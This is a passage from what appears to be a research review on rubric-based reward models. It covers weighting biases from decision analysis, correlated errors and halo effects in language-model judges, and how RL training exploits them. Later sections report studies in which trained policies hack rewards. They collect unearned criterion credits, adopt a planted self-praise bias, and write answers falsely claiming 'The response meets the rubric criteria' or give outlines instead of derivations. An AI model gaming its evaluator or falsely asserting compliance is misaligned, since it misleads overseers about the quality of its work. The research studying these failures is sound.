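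This evidence is correlational, as the researchers acknowledge. They did not train a second policy on rubrics with more absence-based criteria, which would show whether the imbalance caused the decline. They also ran each configuration only once, so the variation between training runs is unknown. Another possible explanation is that the weighted sum let gains in completeness offset losses elsewhere, in which case the way of combining the scores would have contributed to the decline as well as the list of criteria. The direction of the result was consistent, though. Even on science questions, where the decline was smallest, judges without a rubric preferred the trained policy on only 37.6% of prompts.

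### Splitting an attribute gives it more weight

The natural response to an incomplete rubric is to add criteria, but describing an objective in more detail also gives it more weight, even when nobody intends this. When people divide an objective into several attributes, they give the parts more total weight than they gave the whole, which decision analysts call the splitting bias.

Weber, Eisenführ and von Winterfeldt (1988), in *The Effects of Splitting Attributes on Weights in Multiattribute Utility Measurement*, asked people to weight value trees that always had three objectives but described them with three, four, five or six attributes. Participants gave significantly more weight to the parts of the tree that the researchers had described in more detail. This effect appeared with several weighting techniques, but it was somewhat weaker with those that inferred weights from holistic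 judgments than with those that asked about each attribute separately.

Katrin Borcherding and Detlof von Winterfeldt reported the same bias in another experiment that year, and Marttunen and colleagues list three later studies that found it. In *On Attribute Weighting in Value Trees* (Pöyhönen, 1998), one objective's average weight rose from about half to 0.64 when it was presented as four attributes and another objective as two. Warning participants doesn't reliably prevent the bias, which has persisted in studies that instructed them to avoid it. *The threat of weighting biases in environmental decision analysis* (Hämäläinen and Alaja, 2008) describes one such test, with students and local residents, on the regulation of a lake and river system.

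One explanation, proposed in *Quantifying and Mitigating the Splitting Bias and Other Value Tree-Induced Weighting Biases* (2007), is that people start from equal weights and don't adjust them enough. With three objectives, equal weights give each a third. If one objective is split into two attributes, there are four items, and equal weights would give that objective a half.

However, people differ widely around these averages, as Pöyhönen and Hämäläinen (1998) point out in *Notes on the Weighting Biases in Value Trees*. One participant in their study gave an objective 0.77 of the weight before it was split and 0.79 after, and for some participants splitting lowered the weight. The paper's explanation is that the numbers people give mainly reflect which attribute matters more, not by how much, and that these rough numbers change when the analyst rescales them to sum to one.

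Analysts can try to prevent the bias by weighting the main objectives first and then dividing each objective's weight among its parts, but this creates the opposite problem. Suppose one objective has two parts, another has five, and all seven parts matter equally. The second objective should get 2.5 times the weight of the first, but people tend to weight the two objectives more evenly, so each of the five parts gets too little. Marttunen and colleagues call this the asymmetry bias. They examined 61 environmental and energy decisions, nearly all weighted this way, and compared the largest and smallest branches of the tree where the data allowed. In 71% of 103 sets of weights, the average part of the smallest branch had more weight than the average part of the largest.

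Long lists also reduce the weight of the most important attribute. Its average weight was 0.40 in trees with at most five attributes at the lowest level, but 0.18 in trees with more than fifteen. In three cases with 17 to 27 attributes, the five to eight least important ones together weighed as much as the most important one.

The experiments tested people, mostly students, and a language model that writes rubrics may behave differently. But a typical rubric produces the effect however its writer thinks, because each criterion gets its own label. Gunjal and colleagues give each essential criterion a weight of 1.0, so two essential criteria about the same thing count 2.0. Four optional criteria, at 0.3 each, outweigh one essential criterion.

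### The ibuprofen example with a duplicate

In the example of ibuprofen and blood-pressure tablets, the weights were 0.5 for correctness, 0.3 for coverage and 0.2 for clarity. Suppose the author replaces coverage with two attributes, "mentions the relevant risks" and "gives enough background". Each seems as important as coverage did, so each gets 0.3. The weights then add up to 1.3, and the author divides them by 1.3 to keep the scale from 0 to 10. Thorough answers do well on both new attributes, so assume each answer's old coverage score applies to both.

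| Answer | Original total | Total after the split |
|---|---|---|
| A: right but thin | 7.3 | 6.54 |
| B: right and full | 7.4 | 7.54 |
| C: wrong on the central point, exhaustive, clear | 7.0 | 7.69 |

The wrong answer now wins, although the answers and the individual judgments are unchanged. Coverage now has 46% of the total weight, up from 30%, and correctness has 38%, down from 50%. Under GRPO, answer C's advantage would rise from −1.4 to +0.9, so training would make the dangerous answer more likely.

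An auditor could find double counting by reading the list of attributes or by noticing that two columns of scores are nearly identical. It would be harder to spot among twenty criteria with different wording. Fitting the weights to comparisons of whole answers, as ArmoRM does, largely avoids the problem. If two attributes always have the same score, only the sum of their weights affects the fit, so splitting an attribute leaves its total influence about the same.

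### Dividing criteria without counting them twice

*Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling* (Shen, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) presents recursive rubric decomposition, a method developed at Meta that tries to correct omissions and double counting together. A language model reads the prompt and eight sample answers and proposes criteria. If more than two of the answers meet a criterion, it is considered too broad to separate them, and the model divides it into narrower criteria. For example, "mentions the risks" might become "says that ibuprofen can raise blood pressure" and "warns about the kidneys".

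One filter removes criteria that overlap substantially with others. A second removes criteria that favour answers from a weak model, Llama 3 8B, over those from a stronger one, GPT-4o, on the assumption that such criteria reward worse answers. The process stops after 15 rejected proposals. On the JudgeBench benchmark, it expanded the average rubric from 7.4 criteria to about 20.

The researchers justify these steps with a limit on how often a rubric picks the worse of two answers. Each criterion in effect votes for one of them. Let **w** be the list of weights, **μ** the list of how strongly each criterion's vote tends to favour the better answer, and Σ the matrix that records how the criteria's errors vary together. Then, in simplified form,

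$$P(\text{wrong choice}) \le \exp\!\left(-\frac{1}{2}\cdot\frac{(\mathbf{w}^\top \boldsymbol{\mu})^2}{\mathbf{w}^\top \Sigma\, \mathbf{w}}\right)$$

A higher fraction in the exponent lowers the limit on mistakes. Two equally reliable criteria with independent errors give twice the fraction of one criterion. Adding a copy of either criterion to the rubric reduces this from 2 times to 1.8 times, because the copy adds no new information and counts the original's errors twice.

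To reduce double counting, Shen and colleagues estimate Σ from unlabelled answers and set the weights by Σ^(−1/2), a procedure called whitening. If all the criteria have the same variance, two near-copies get a weight of about 0.71 each and an independent criterion gets 1. Together the near-copies then count about 1.4 times as much as the independent criterion, instead of twice as much, so some double counting remains.

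The table shows how often two judges chose the better answer. JudgeBench contains 350 difficult pairs of answers on subjects such as mathematics and coding, and Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE) contains 10,200 pairs with human preferences.

| Rubric | GPT-4o, JudgeBench | GPT-4o, PPE | Llama 3.1 405B, JudgeBench | Llama 3.1 405B, PPE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.6% | 67.1% | 57.4% | 66.9% |
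| Written from the prompt alone | 42.9% | 55.2% | 41.5% | 56.7% |
| Written from the prompt and sample answers | 66.8% | 64.7% | 56.0% | 65.9% |
| Recursive, equal weights | 70.0% | 71.2% | 61.1% | 68.2% |
| Recursive, weights from a language model | 72.4% | 72.6% | 63.5% | 69.7% |
| Recursive, whitened weights | 73.3% | 73.7% | 64.8% | 70.9% |

Both judges did much worse with rubrics that the language model wrote from the prompt alone than with no rubric. Writing rubrics this way is top-down structuring without any options in view, and it had the weakness Morton and Fasolo suspected. Adding sample answers helped a great deal, but the simple rubrics still did slightly worse than no rubric in three of the four columns. Decomposition and filtering produced most of the further improvement. Whitening was better than the language model's own weights in every column, but only by about one point.

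The quality of the sample answers mattered more than the weights. When Shen and colleagues replaced the samples from Gemini 2.5 Pro with ones from a small Llama model, GPT-4o's accuracy on JudgeBench fell from 73.3% to 60.3%. A rubric built from sample answers can cover only the differences they show, and a policy in training may later produce faults that none of the samples had.

Correlation is also an imperfect sign of double counting. "Names the right drug" and "gives the right dose" may be correlated because good answers get both right, but a patient needs both. Whitening would lower their weights as if they were partly redundant. The filter for wrong direction could also remove useful criteria. If GPT-4o's answers are longer than the weak model's, a criterion against padding might favour the weak model and be filtered out, although Mahmoud and colleagues found that rubrics already contain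 few such criteria.

Shen and colleagues also used their rubrics to train two small policies. With whitened weights, the reward for one, Qwen3-4B, rose by about 150 to 160% during training, compared with 10 to 20% for earlier rubric methods. This increase alone doesn't show that the answers improved, since the proxy reward also rises during reward hacking. On the hard part of HealthBench, the same policy gained 12.5 points for completeness and 5.5 for accuracy. The gain in accuracy is encouraging, but HealthBench and BiGGen Bench, the other benchmark they used, both score answers against written criteria. The policy that Mahmoud and colleagues trained with the strong judge also kept improving on HealthBench, even though judges without a rubric preferred the model it had started from.

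## Scoring each attribute: random error, halo effects and judge mistakes

A judge can make mistakes when scoring the attributes a rubric author has chosen. If the mistakes are random, they partly cancel when a formula adds up the separate scores, which decision analysts see as a reason to decompose. But language-model judges often make the same mistake repeatedly, and training favours the answers that cause it.

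### How errors cancel

Suppose each attribute score equals the correct score plus a random error with a mean of zero and a variance of σ². The weights w_j add up to one. If the errors are independent, the error of the weighted total has variance

$$\sigma^2 \sum_{j=1}^{k} w_j^2$$

With k equal weights, the variance of the total's error is σ²/k. The weights in the ibuprofen example (0.5, 0.3 and 0.2) give 0.38σ². If each score has a typical error (standard deviation) of 1 point, the total therefore has a typical error of √0.38, or about 0.62 points. The dangerous answer, C, trailed the best answer, B, by 0.4 points. With normally distributed errors, the decomposed total would put C ahead of B 32% of the time. A judge who rated whole answers with a typical error of 1 point would do so 39% of the time.

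If instead every pair of errors has correlation ρ, the variance becomes

$$\sigma^2\Big[\rho + (1-\rho)\sum_{j=1}^{k} w_j^2\Big]$$

The table shows the typical error of the total when each score has a typical error of 1 point.

| Correlation between errors | Three attributes (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) | Twenty equal criteria |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.62 | 0.22 |
| 0.5 | 0.83 | 0.72 |
| 0.9 | 0.97 | 0.95 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

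Averaging over twenty criteria instead of three reduces error a lot if the errors are independent, but very little if they are strongly correlated. Averaging also doesn't remove a constant bias, so if a judge overrates every attribute by one point, the average is one point too high.

The comparison with a holistic rating assumes that people judge a whole answer about as precisely as a single attribute. They may do worse, because they have to weigh everything at once. But Cho (1992) points out in *Effects of Decomposition Level on the Intrarater Reliability of Multiattribute Alternative Evaluation* that decomposition adds its own errors, because the weights are imprecise and the formula may not fit the person's values.

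### Experiments with human raters

*Random Error in Holistic Evaluations and Additive Decompositions of Multi-attribute Utility* (Ravinder, 1992) measured random error by asking people to evaluate the same options on two occasions. One group saw options with three attributes and the other saw options with five. In both groups, additive totals had significantly less random error than holistic ratings. If errors were independent, totals over five attributes should have been more reliable than totals over three, but the difference was not significant. The errors may have been correlated, or the difference may have been too small to detect.

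Cho varied the level of decomposition more widely. Participants rated six hypothetical jobs in four ways, from a single overall rating to separate ratings on twelve attributes, and repeated the task two weeks later. The more attributes they used, the closer their second scores came to their first, though each increase helped less than the one before. But the correlation between the two sessions' scores did not change significantly, so decomposition may not have made the ranking of the jobs more consistent.

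One possible reason is that adding up attributes also shrinks the differences between the options. A job with high pay and a long commute gets one high score and one low one, so its total is near the middle. If the attributes vary independently, and so do the errors, both kinds of variation shrink by the same factor. This matters for reward models because best-of-n sampling depends only on the ranking, and GRPO divides by the spread of the rewards. Smaller errors improve training only if they shrink relative to the differences between answers.

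Raters also tend to agree more when they score each criterion separately. Arkes, Shaffer and Dawes (2006), in *Comparing holistic and disaggregated ratings in the evaluation of scientific presentations*, had some participants give convention talks one overall rating and others rate them on five criteria. Raters who used the criteria agreed better in four of the six sessions, significantly so in three. They also agreed better when rating posters, but that difference was not significant. The US National Institutes of Health had declined to adopt separate ratings for grant proposals, on the grounds that nobody had tested them on scientific material, so the researchers ran these studies.

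*Assessing the merits and faults of holistic and disaggregated judgments* (Arkes, González-Vallejo and colleagues, 2010) reports later experiments on rating colleges and job applicants. Participants also compared the options in pairs, and the researchers checked the ratings against the resulting ranking. Totals of separate ratings matched this ranking better than holistic ratings did when there were 10 colleges, but not when there were 60. In all three experiments, participants preferred to give holistic ratings. The researchers tested whether people prefer holistic ratings because they make it easier to let in appealing but illegitimate considerations. In the experiment on job applicants, separate ratings did generally distinguish more sharply between the most and least relevant information.

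Fischer (1977), in *Convergent validation of decomposed multi-attribute utility assessment procedures*, found that decomposed and holistic methods assigned very similar values to jobs with three attributes, with or without risk. *An Investigation of Decomposed and Holistic Judgments in Multiattribute Decision Making* (1997) compared holistic judgment with two decision-analysis techniques on stability over time, agreement between methods and agreement with an objective criterion, and found that whether decomposition had an advantage depended on the measure. The human evidence therefore supports a modest gain in consistency from decomposition, but consistency does not guarantee accuracy.

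### Language models repeat their errors

Random error is a small part of the problem with language-model judges. Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, had 12 language models score 977 Brazilian school essays three times each on the five skills in the official marking scheme. The variation in the total scores had these sources:

| Source | Share of variation |
|---|---|
| Differences between essays and between their topics | 60.2% |
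| Some judges being stricter than others | 16.7% |
| A judge's reaction to a particular essay | 14.3% |
| Random variation between repeated calls | 7.8% |
| A judge's reaction to a particular topic | 1.0% |

A judge's general strictness hardly affects training, because it shifts the scores of all the answers to a prompt together, but its reaction to a particular answer does, and that reaction recurs in every call. According to these figures, averaging repeated calls, however many, would remove at most 35% of the combined error in the third and fourth rows. Sunkavalli also compared the judges with trained human raters on four sets of American school essays. There was only one set on which the best judge came closer to one trained rater's scores than a second trained rater did.

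Benchmarks that use a single judge have the same limitation. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) shows that as the number of test items grows, the reliability of a comparison between AI systems approaches

$$\frac{\sigma_s^2}{\sigma_s^2 + \sigma_{sj}^2}$$

where σ_s² is the real variation between the systems and σ_sj² is the variation caused by a judge's leanings toward particular systems. More items don't reduce σ_sj². In one case, two judges with 30 items were as reliable as one judge with 77, and no number of items would have brought a single judge to a reliability of 0.80.

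Different judges also make many of the same mistakes. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) gave several judges 5,003 human-labeled pairs, each made up of an answer and a criterion. One judge, Jev, returns only probabilities and writes no reasoning. Three language models then judged the pairs on which Jev was most confidently wrong. Their verdicts repeated Jev's error 96.0% of the time, compared with the 50.3% expected if the errors were independent. Some of the labels may be wrong, since human raters can follow conventions that the written criteria leave out. But if the labels are right, a panel of judges from different companies will correct fewer mistakes than it would if the judges' errors were independent.

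### The halo effect

The halo effect is the influence of an overall impression on judgments of separate attributes. Edward Thorndike described it in 1920, and *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (2024) adapts a standard test of it to language models. The model rates one attribute of something with and without a favourable or unfavourable remark about an unrelated attribute, and any shift in the rating is a halo effect. A halo raises ρ in the error formula because a favourable impression of an answer's tone, for example, may raise a judge's scores for correctness, coverage and clarity together.

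Correlated scores alone don't prove that there is a halo, because a good answer may really be both correct and clear. HelpSteer2, a widely used dataset from NVIDIA, illustrates the difficulty. As Wang, Dong and colleagues (2024) explain in *HelpSteer2*, at least three people rated each answer from 0 to 4 on five attributes. Helpfulness had the following correlations with the others:

| Attribute | Correlation with helpfulness |
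|---|---|
| Correctness | 0.94 |
| Coherence | 0.50 |
| Complexity | 0.18 |
| Verbosity | 0.06 |

The researchers explain the first figure by noting that nearly all the answers were coherent, so correctness decided how helpful they were. However, the correlation is about as high as one would expect between two sets of ratings of the same attribute. Individual annotators' correctness ratings agreed at 0.79 on a scale where 1 is perfect, which implies a correlation of about 0.92 between the averages of two groups of three annotators. Whether or not a halo effect is responsible, a reward model that scores both attributes gets little more information than it would from one, and counts that information twice. The low figures for complexity and verbosity show that annotators didn't give good answers high scores on everything, although a high verbosity score isn't clearly praise.

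A model judge's scores for different attributes can correlate much more strongly than human raters' scores on the same material. *Large Language Models are Inconsistent and Biased Evaluators* (2024) reports a correlation of 0.98 between attributes that GPT-4 scored in a single prompt, compared with 0.32 for human raters. A language model writes its scores one after another, and each new score depends partly on the ones already written. *Style Outweighs Substance* (2024) analyzed GPT-4o's scores on five attributes statistically and found that correctness, completeness and style mostly reflected one underlying factor, while safety and conciseness did not. An auditor who saw a low correctness score from such a judge couldn't be sure that the judge had found a factual error.

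Sunkavalli tried to separate the halo from real quality by removing the effects of essay quality, judge strictness and the difficulty of each skill. The remaining correlation between a judge's part-scores averaged 0.26 and ranged from 0.15 to 0.49. When judges and people scored the same essays on the same traits, no judge had a stronger halo than the more halo-prone of the two human raters, although a first comparison had suggested that the judges' halo was at least as strong as that of trained people. The estimates varied a great deal with the essays and the statistical model, so it remains unclear whether judges or people have the stronger halo.

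A simple remedy is to score each attribute in a separate call, so that the judge can't see its other scores. For six cheaper judges, this reduced the median remaining correlation from 0.31 to 0.16. If the remaining correlation were all error, then by the formula the variance of an equally weighted total of five scores would fall by about a quarter.

Checking each criterion in a separate call has made less difference to the accuracy of yes-or-no verdicts. Mahmoud and colleagues compared judges with medical experts and found that checking criteria one at a time instead of all together changed the judges' agreement with the experts by less than 1.5 percentage points.

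When a judge gives part-scores and an overall verdict together, the verdict may not follow from the scores. *Towards Provably Unbiased LLM Judges via Bias-Bounded Evaluation* (2026) reports that a model fitted to the part-scores could explain 74% of the variation in overall verdicts for GPT-4o-mini, but only 10% for a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1. The part-scores may therefore be a poor guide to the reward when aggregation is implicit. A written formula avoids this problem because it calculates the total from the scores.

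### How training exploits a judge's mistakes

*Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of judge errors in reinforcement learning, concludes that judges checking an answer against criteria fail mostly by marking unmet criteria as met. In training, this is more dangerous than wrongly withholding a reward, because it rewards the policy for something it hasn't done and makes similar answers more likely.

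Mahmoud and colleagues also measured how such mistakes accumulated as they trained policies on medical and science rubrics. Either a weak judge (GPT-4o-mini) or a strong one (GPT-OSS-120B) supplied the reward. Every 25 training steps, their panel of three frontier models scored the same answers against the same rubrics, so any gap between the training judge's scores and the panel's came from the judging rather than the rubrics.

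Their main measure is the exploitation rate, the share of newly credited criteria that the panel rejects:

$$\text{exploitation rate} = \frac{\sum_{c \in R} w_c}{\sum_{c \in N} w_c}$$

N is the set of criteria, across all prompts, that the training judge marks as met at one checkpoint but not at the previous one. R is the subset of N that all three panel members say the answer fails, and w_c is the weight of criterion c. A rate of zero means that each new credit was accepted by at least one panel member. The measure is conservative because one member's acceptance is enough to keep a criterion out of R.

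| Judge and subject | Wrongly accepted before training | Wrongly rejected before training | Exploitation rate during training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak, medicine | 10.3% | 6.8% | Rose from 39% to 65% |
| Weak, science | 19.8% | 4.4% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| Strong, medicine | 4.8% | 3.2% | 15–21%, no upward trend |
| Strong, science | 5.5% | 2.4% | 19–28%, no upward trend |

With the weak judge, the training reward rose sharply while the panel's score levelled off. Policies of 14 and 32 billion parameters scored higher with the panel than the original 7-billion-parameter policy, but their exploitation rates climbed by about the same amount. On HealthBench, the medical policy trained with the weak judge peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450.

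The exploitation rate may have risen partly because the policy had already met the criteria it could meet honestly. After that, fewer of its new credits are deserved, so the rate can increase even if the number of wrong credits doesn't. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) avoids this problem by measuring the fraction of criteria that the training judge accepts and a stronger judge rejects. Still, the decline on HealthBench suggests that the medical policy's answers really got worse.

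The gap between the judges is small on an ordinary accuracy test. Against medical experts' verdicts, on a scale from 0 to 100, the weak judge scored 76.3, the strong one 80.2, and the panel members between 79.7 and 80.9. But the weak judge gave about seven times as many wrong credits during training, so judges, like repaired reward models, need to be tested under optimization.

The researchers sorted 53,447 wrong credits into three types, which are easiest to see with criteria for the ibuprofen question:

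- Partial satisfaction (36.0%). The criterion asks for warnings about both blood pressure and the kidneys, and the judge accepts an answer that mentions only blood pressure.
- Treating something implied as stated (34.6%). The criterion asks the answer to explain why the user should consult a pharmacist. The answer only says to consult one, and the judge supplies the reason itself.
- Imprecise matching (29.4%). The criterion asks for the fact that ibuprofen can make blood-pressure medicines less effective, and the judge accepts a general remark about drug interactions.

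The proportions were almost the same for both judges, in both subjects and throughout training. Giving each requirement its own criterion and a share of the original weight could prevent many failures of the first type.

Better judges reduce the problem but may also make it harder to detect. *Checking the Checkers* describes an experiment in which policies exploited judges that did not reason before scoring, whatever the judges' size. Policies trained with reasoning judges learned to produce answers that also fooled the gold judge, so the usual warning sign, a falling gold score, was missing.

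### Planting a bias in the judge

In ordinary training, nobody knows all of a judge's biases or exactly when a policy starts to exploit one. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, got around this by planting the bias themselves. Their test environment, CHERRL, adds a bonus to the score from an ordinary rubric judge:

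$$J_{\text{biased}} = J_{\text{unbiased}} + \alpha\, b$$

A second judge sets b to 1 if the answer has a chosen feature and to 0 otherwise. The four features were particular words, phrases of blessing, explicit self-praise and a specific layout. The researchers trained a 4-billion-parameter policy with each feature on two datasets, HealthBench and the instruction-following set VerInstruct, with α = 0.5. They defined the start of reward hacking as the step when the two scores had clearly separated and the feature had become common among high-scoring answers.

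The policy exploited the bias in six of the eight settings. To explain the timing, the researchers took the first 60 steps and divided the odds that a successful answer had the feature by the odds that an unsuccessful one did. A ratio below 1 means the feature is more common in unsuccessful answers.

| Dataset | Planted bias | Odds ratio | Start of reward hacking (step) |
|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | Blessings | 1.02 | 68 |
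| HealthBench | Particular words | 0.91 | 91 |
| HealthBench | Self-praise | 0.57 | 460 |
| VerInstruct | Particular words | 1.09 | 116 |
| VerInstruct | Layout | 0.86 | 301 |
| VerInstruct | Self-praise | 0.53 | 478 |

Within each dataset, the policy exploited a feature sooner if that feature already tended to appear in good answers. Rewarding good answers then also rewarded the feature, so it became more common even before the policy discovered the bonus. The policy exploited the features in the same order at other bonus sizes. The layout bias also spread slowly after the policy discovered it, probably because the policy had trouble producing the layout. When asked for the layout directly, the policy succeeded only 66% of the time, compared with at least 95% for the other features.

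Self-praise was the last bias to appear and did the most damage. On HealthBench, the policy scored 42.8 before training and 47.4 after training with the unbiased judge, but only 36.1 after learning self-praise. A short trial run could miss a bias that appears this late. The experiments used only one small policy, and a fixed bonus for a single feature is simpler than a real judge's mix of preferences. Longer training might also have produced reward hacking in the two settings where it did not appear.

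### Policies that claim to meet the criteria

A policy can learn to praise itself without a planted bonus. In *OPD Before RL*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026) trained small policies on science questions, using a judge that marked each criterion true or false without explanation. Before reinforcement learning, some policies had learned to imitate answers from a larger model that had been shown the rubric and told to maximize the rubric score.

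After 600 steps of reinforcement learning, 75.2% of such a policy's answers mentioned the rubric or asserted their own correctness, structure or length, according to a keyword search. When asked to derive a formula in statistical physics, the policy gave an answer that claimed to have presented each part of the derivation and added, "The response meets the rubric criteria." That answer earned full marks, while another policy's answer that did contain formulas earned 0.648.

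The researchers then told the same judge to regrade the flagged answers, giving no credit for claims alone and quoting the text that satisfied each criterion. The average score over all answers, including those not flagged, fell from 0.830 to 0.404. A single false assurance could make all of an answer's original verdicts wrong, even though they had looked like evidence on many separate points. Adding criteria gives no protection in this extreme case of correlated errors.

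Such answers can also prevent training from correcting the problem. In 41.2% of the groups, all eight answers to a prompt got full marks on the rubric. Equal rewards give no training signal under GRPO, so training on those groups could not favour answers that gave a real derivation over answers that only promised one.

The instruction to maximize the score was not the only cause. In another run, the larger model could see the rubric and simply wrote complete answers, but the policy learned to write outlines. When asked why solid-state drives don't need defragmenting, it listed what an answer should explain and received 30 out of 30 points. Regrading lowered that policy's average score from 0.677 to 0.362.

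The policy's preparation made a large difference. Some policies had instead written their own answers and learned from the larger model's probabilities for each next word. After 600 steps, the search flagged only 1.7% of one such policy's answers, and regrading lowered its score only from 0.894 to 0.889. The researchers suggest that the imitated answers already contained claims of compliance, which reinforcement learning then amplified. This fits the CHERRL results, in which self-praise took more than 450 steps to emerge in a policy that had not first imitated such answers.

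Most of the correction came from the new instructions, which alone lowered the average score to 0.422. Adding a check that the quotations contained real content lowered it only slightly more. The judge could therefore detect most of the empty claims when prompted to look for them. However, the researchers used the stricter instructions only to regrade finished answers, so a policy trained against them might still learn other ways to get undeserved credit.

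## Setting the weights: stated importance and actual influence

After choosing the attributes and finding a reliable judge, a rubric author still has to decide how much each attribute counts. Many set the weights by importance, as Gunjal and colleagues did with labels such as "Essential" and "Optional". Decision analysts have long warned against relying on importance alone. Parnell and Trainor (2009) write that a weight depends on both an attribute's importance and the range over which it varies, but that many analysts who don't know the theory consider only importance.

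### Why importance needs a range

In a weighted sum, the weights act as exchange rates. With weights of 0.5 for correctness and 0.3 for coverage, ten extra points of coverage make up for six lost points of correctness. Whether that is reasonable depends on what the ends of each scale mean. If 0 for correctness means dangerous advice and 10 means flawless advice, six points is a large difference. If 0 means a few minor slips, six points is a small difference and correctness should have a much lower weight, even though being correct matters just as much. People therefore can't judge how much weight correctness should have until they define both ends of its scale.

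Monat (2009), in *The benefits of global scaling in multi-criteria decision analysis*, gives an example with three cars.

| Car | Price | Miles per gallon | Performance | Style |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accord | $16,100 | 26 | 8 | 7 |
| Saturn | $16,000 | 23 | 5 | 5 |
| Cavalier | $15,900 | 22 | 5 | 4 |

The buyer gives price a weight of 0.7 and the other attributes 0.1 each. Analysts commonly rescale each attribute so that the worst available option scores 0 and the best scores 10. The Cavalier then gets all 10 points for price because it is $200 cheaper, and it beats the Accord 7.0 to 3.0. The weight of 0.7 suited the price range of about $8,000 that the buyer had in mind, but not a range of $200.

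The correction multiplies each original weight γ_i by the fraction of the original range R_i that the available options cover, r_i, and rescales the results to sum to one:

$$\lambda_i = \frac{\gamma_i\, r_i/R_i}{\sum_j \gamma_j\, r_j/R_j}$$

The weight of price falls from 0.70 to 0.18, and the Accord wins by 8.2 to 1.8.

### Asking about swings and trade-offs

Swing weighting asks the buyer to compare attributes over stated ranges. The analyst describes an imaginary car with the worst value on every attribute and asks which attribute the buyer would most like to raise to its best value. That change, or swing, gets 100 points. The buyer then rates the other swings against it, for example a swing in style from 4 to 7, and the analyst divides all the points by their sum to get the weights. *SMARTS and SMARTER* (Edwards and Barron, 1994) made swing weights part of a simple scoring method.

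The swing of a pass-or-fail criterion is the change from failing it to meeting it. The criterion's weight should therefore reflect how much that change improves an answer, which may be only a little even if the criterion concerns something as serious as safety.

Keeney and Raiffa's trade-off procedure avoids asking for ratings of importance altogether. Sun, Kroesen and Rezaei (2026), in *Anchoring Bias in the Tradeoff Procedure Within Multi-Attribute Value Theory*, set out the steps. The person first picks the most important attribute, B. The analyst then describes an option that is at its best on another attribute, k, and at its worst on everything else. The person says what level x of attribute B, with everything else at its worst, would make a second option equally good. Since the two options have the same total,

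$$w_k = w_B\, v_B(x)$$

where v_B(x) is the value of level x on a scale from 0 to 1. One such question for each remaining attribute, and the rule that the weights sum to one, determine all the weights.

Suppose the ibuprofen rubric's author says that 10 points of coverage are worth 6 points of correctness, and 10 points of clarity are worth 4. Coverage then has 0.6 times the weight of correctness and clarity has 0.4 times, so the weights are 0.5 for correctness, 0.3 for coverage and 0.2 for clarity. From the questions, the author can also see that these weights make an exhaustive but completely wrong answer as good as one that scores 6 for correctness and 0 for coverage. An author who can't accept any such exchange has reason to doubt the weighted sum itself.

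The wording of the questions still affects the result. Sun and colleagues asked 336 people to trade off rent, commuting distance and distance to the shops when choosing a flat. The average weights were 0.59, 0.27 and 0.14 when every question used the most important attribute as the yardstick, and 0.55, 0.33 and 0.12 when every question used the least important one. The researchers attribute the difference to anchoring, in which people start from the worst level of the attribute they are adjusting and don't move far enough from it. Combining both sets of questions produced weights mostly in between.

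### People adjust their weights too little

Von Nitzsch and Weber (1993), in *The Effect of Attribute Ranges on Weights in Multiattribute Utility Measurements*, tested whether people change their weights when an attribute's range changes. They devised an index that is 0 if a person makes no adjustment and 1 if the adjustment is as large as the theory requires. According to Monat's review, their participants averaged only 0.34. This under-adjustment was smaller when the researchers inferred weights by regression than when they asked for them directly.

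Fischer (1995), in *Range Sensitivity of Attribute Weights in Multiattribute Value Models*, compared three ways of asking. Monat reports these index values from the experiments:

| Question | Range sensitivity index |
|---|---|
| How important is the attribute? | 0.12 |
| How valuable is the swing? | 0.62 |
| What trade-off would you accept? | 0.63 to 0.78 |

Even 0.62 may be too low. With that much adjustment, price still has a weight of 0.51 in Monat's example, and the Cavalier still wins by 5.07 to 4.94. The example is deliberately unfavourable because it combines a heavy weight with almost identical prices. Smaller errors would often leave the choice unchanged.

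In *Are Importance Weights Sensitive to the Range of Alternatives in Multiattribute Utility Measurement?*, Gabrielli and von Winterfeldt (1978) suggested that people have general notions of importance that don't depend on the decision at hand. Monat therefore recommends asking people for those general weights and setting the ends of each scale at what they would call terrible and excellent, regardless of the available options. In an experiment with 42 students and staff, this method ranked the Saturn above the slightly cheaper Cavalier for everyone. Swing weights and stretched scales reversed that order for six people. The test covered only cases chosen to expose the weakness of stretched scales, but the remedy is relevant to reward models because a judge's 0-to-10 scale is usually fixed in the same way.

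### Equal weights often predict well

Errors in the weights may matter less than they seem to. *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (Dawes, 1979) compared people's predictions with weighted sums of the same information. Some sums used equal weights and others used random weights, with only the signs fixed so that each attribute counted in the right direction. The table gives the correlation between prediction and outcome.

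| Outcome | People | Random weights | Equal weights | Regression weights, tested on new cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or neurosis | 0.28 | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| Grades, predicted by students in Illinois | 0.33 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Grades, predicted by students in Oregon | 0.37 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Later ratings by professors | 0.19 | 0.39 | 0.48 | 0.38 |

On average, random weights did better than people in all four cases, and equal weights did better than random ones. Equal weights also beat regression weights in three cases, because regression fits some of the noise in its sample. Dawes concludes that people are good at choosing what to look at but bad at combining that information.

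*Estimating Coefficients in Linear Models* (Wainer, 1976) offers a proof that equal weights lose little predictive accuracy. When k uncorrelated predictors have true weights spread evenly between 0.25 and 0.75, Wainer calculates that replacing every weight with 0.5 loses an expected k/96 of the variance in the outcome. The proof omits a factor of two, but the correct loss, k/48, is still only about 6% for three predictors.

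These results hold only if the attributes are on comparable scales, each points in a known direction, and they are not negatively correlated. Wainer also limits the conclusion to people who are "interested solely in prediction".

An experiment on personal preferences gave a less favourable result. Schoemaker and Waid (1982), in *An Experimental Comparison of Different Approaches to Determining Weights in Additive Utility Models*, asked 70 people to evaluate hypothetical college applicants on two test scores, school grades and extracurricular activities. They derived each person's weights in five ways:

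- regression on the person's overall ratings of 10 or 15 applicants
- trade-off questions
- repeated comparisons of pairs of attributes
- dividing 100 points among the attributes
- equal weights

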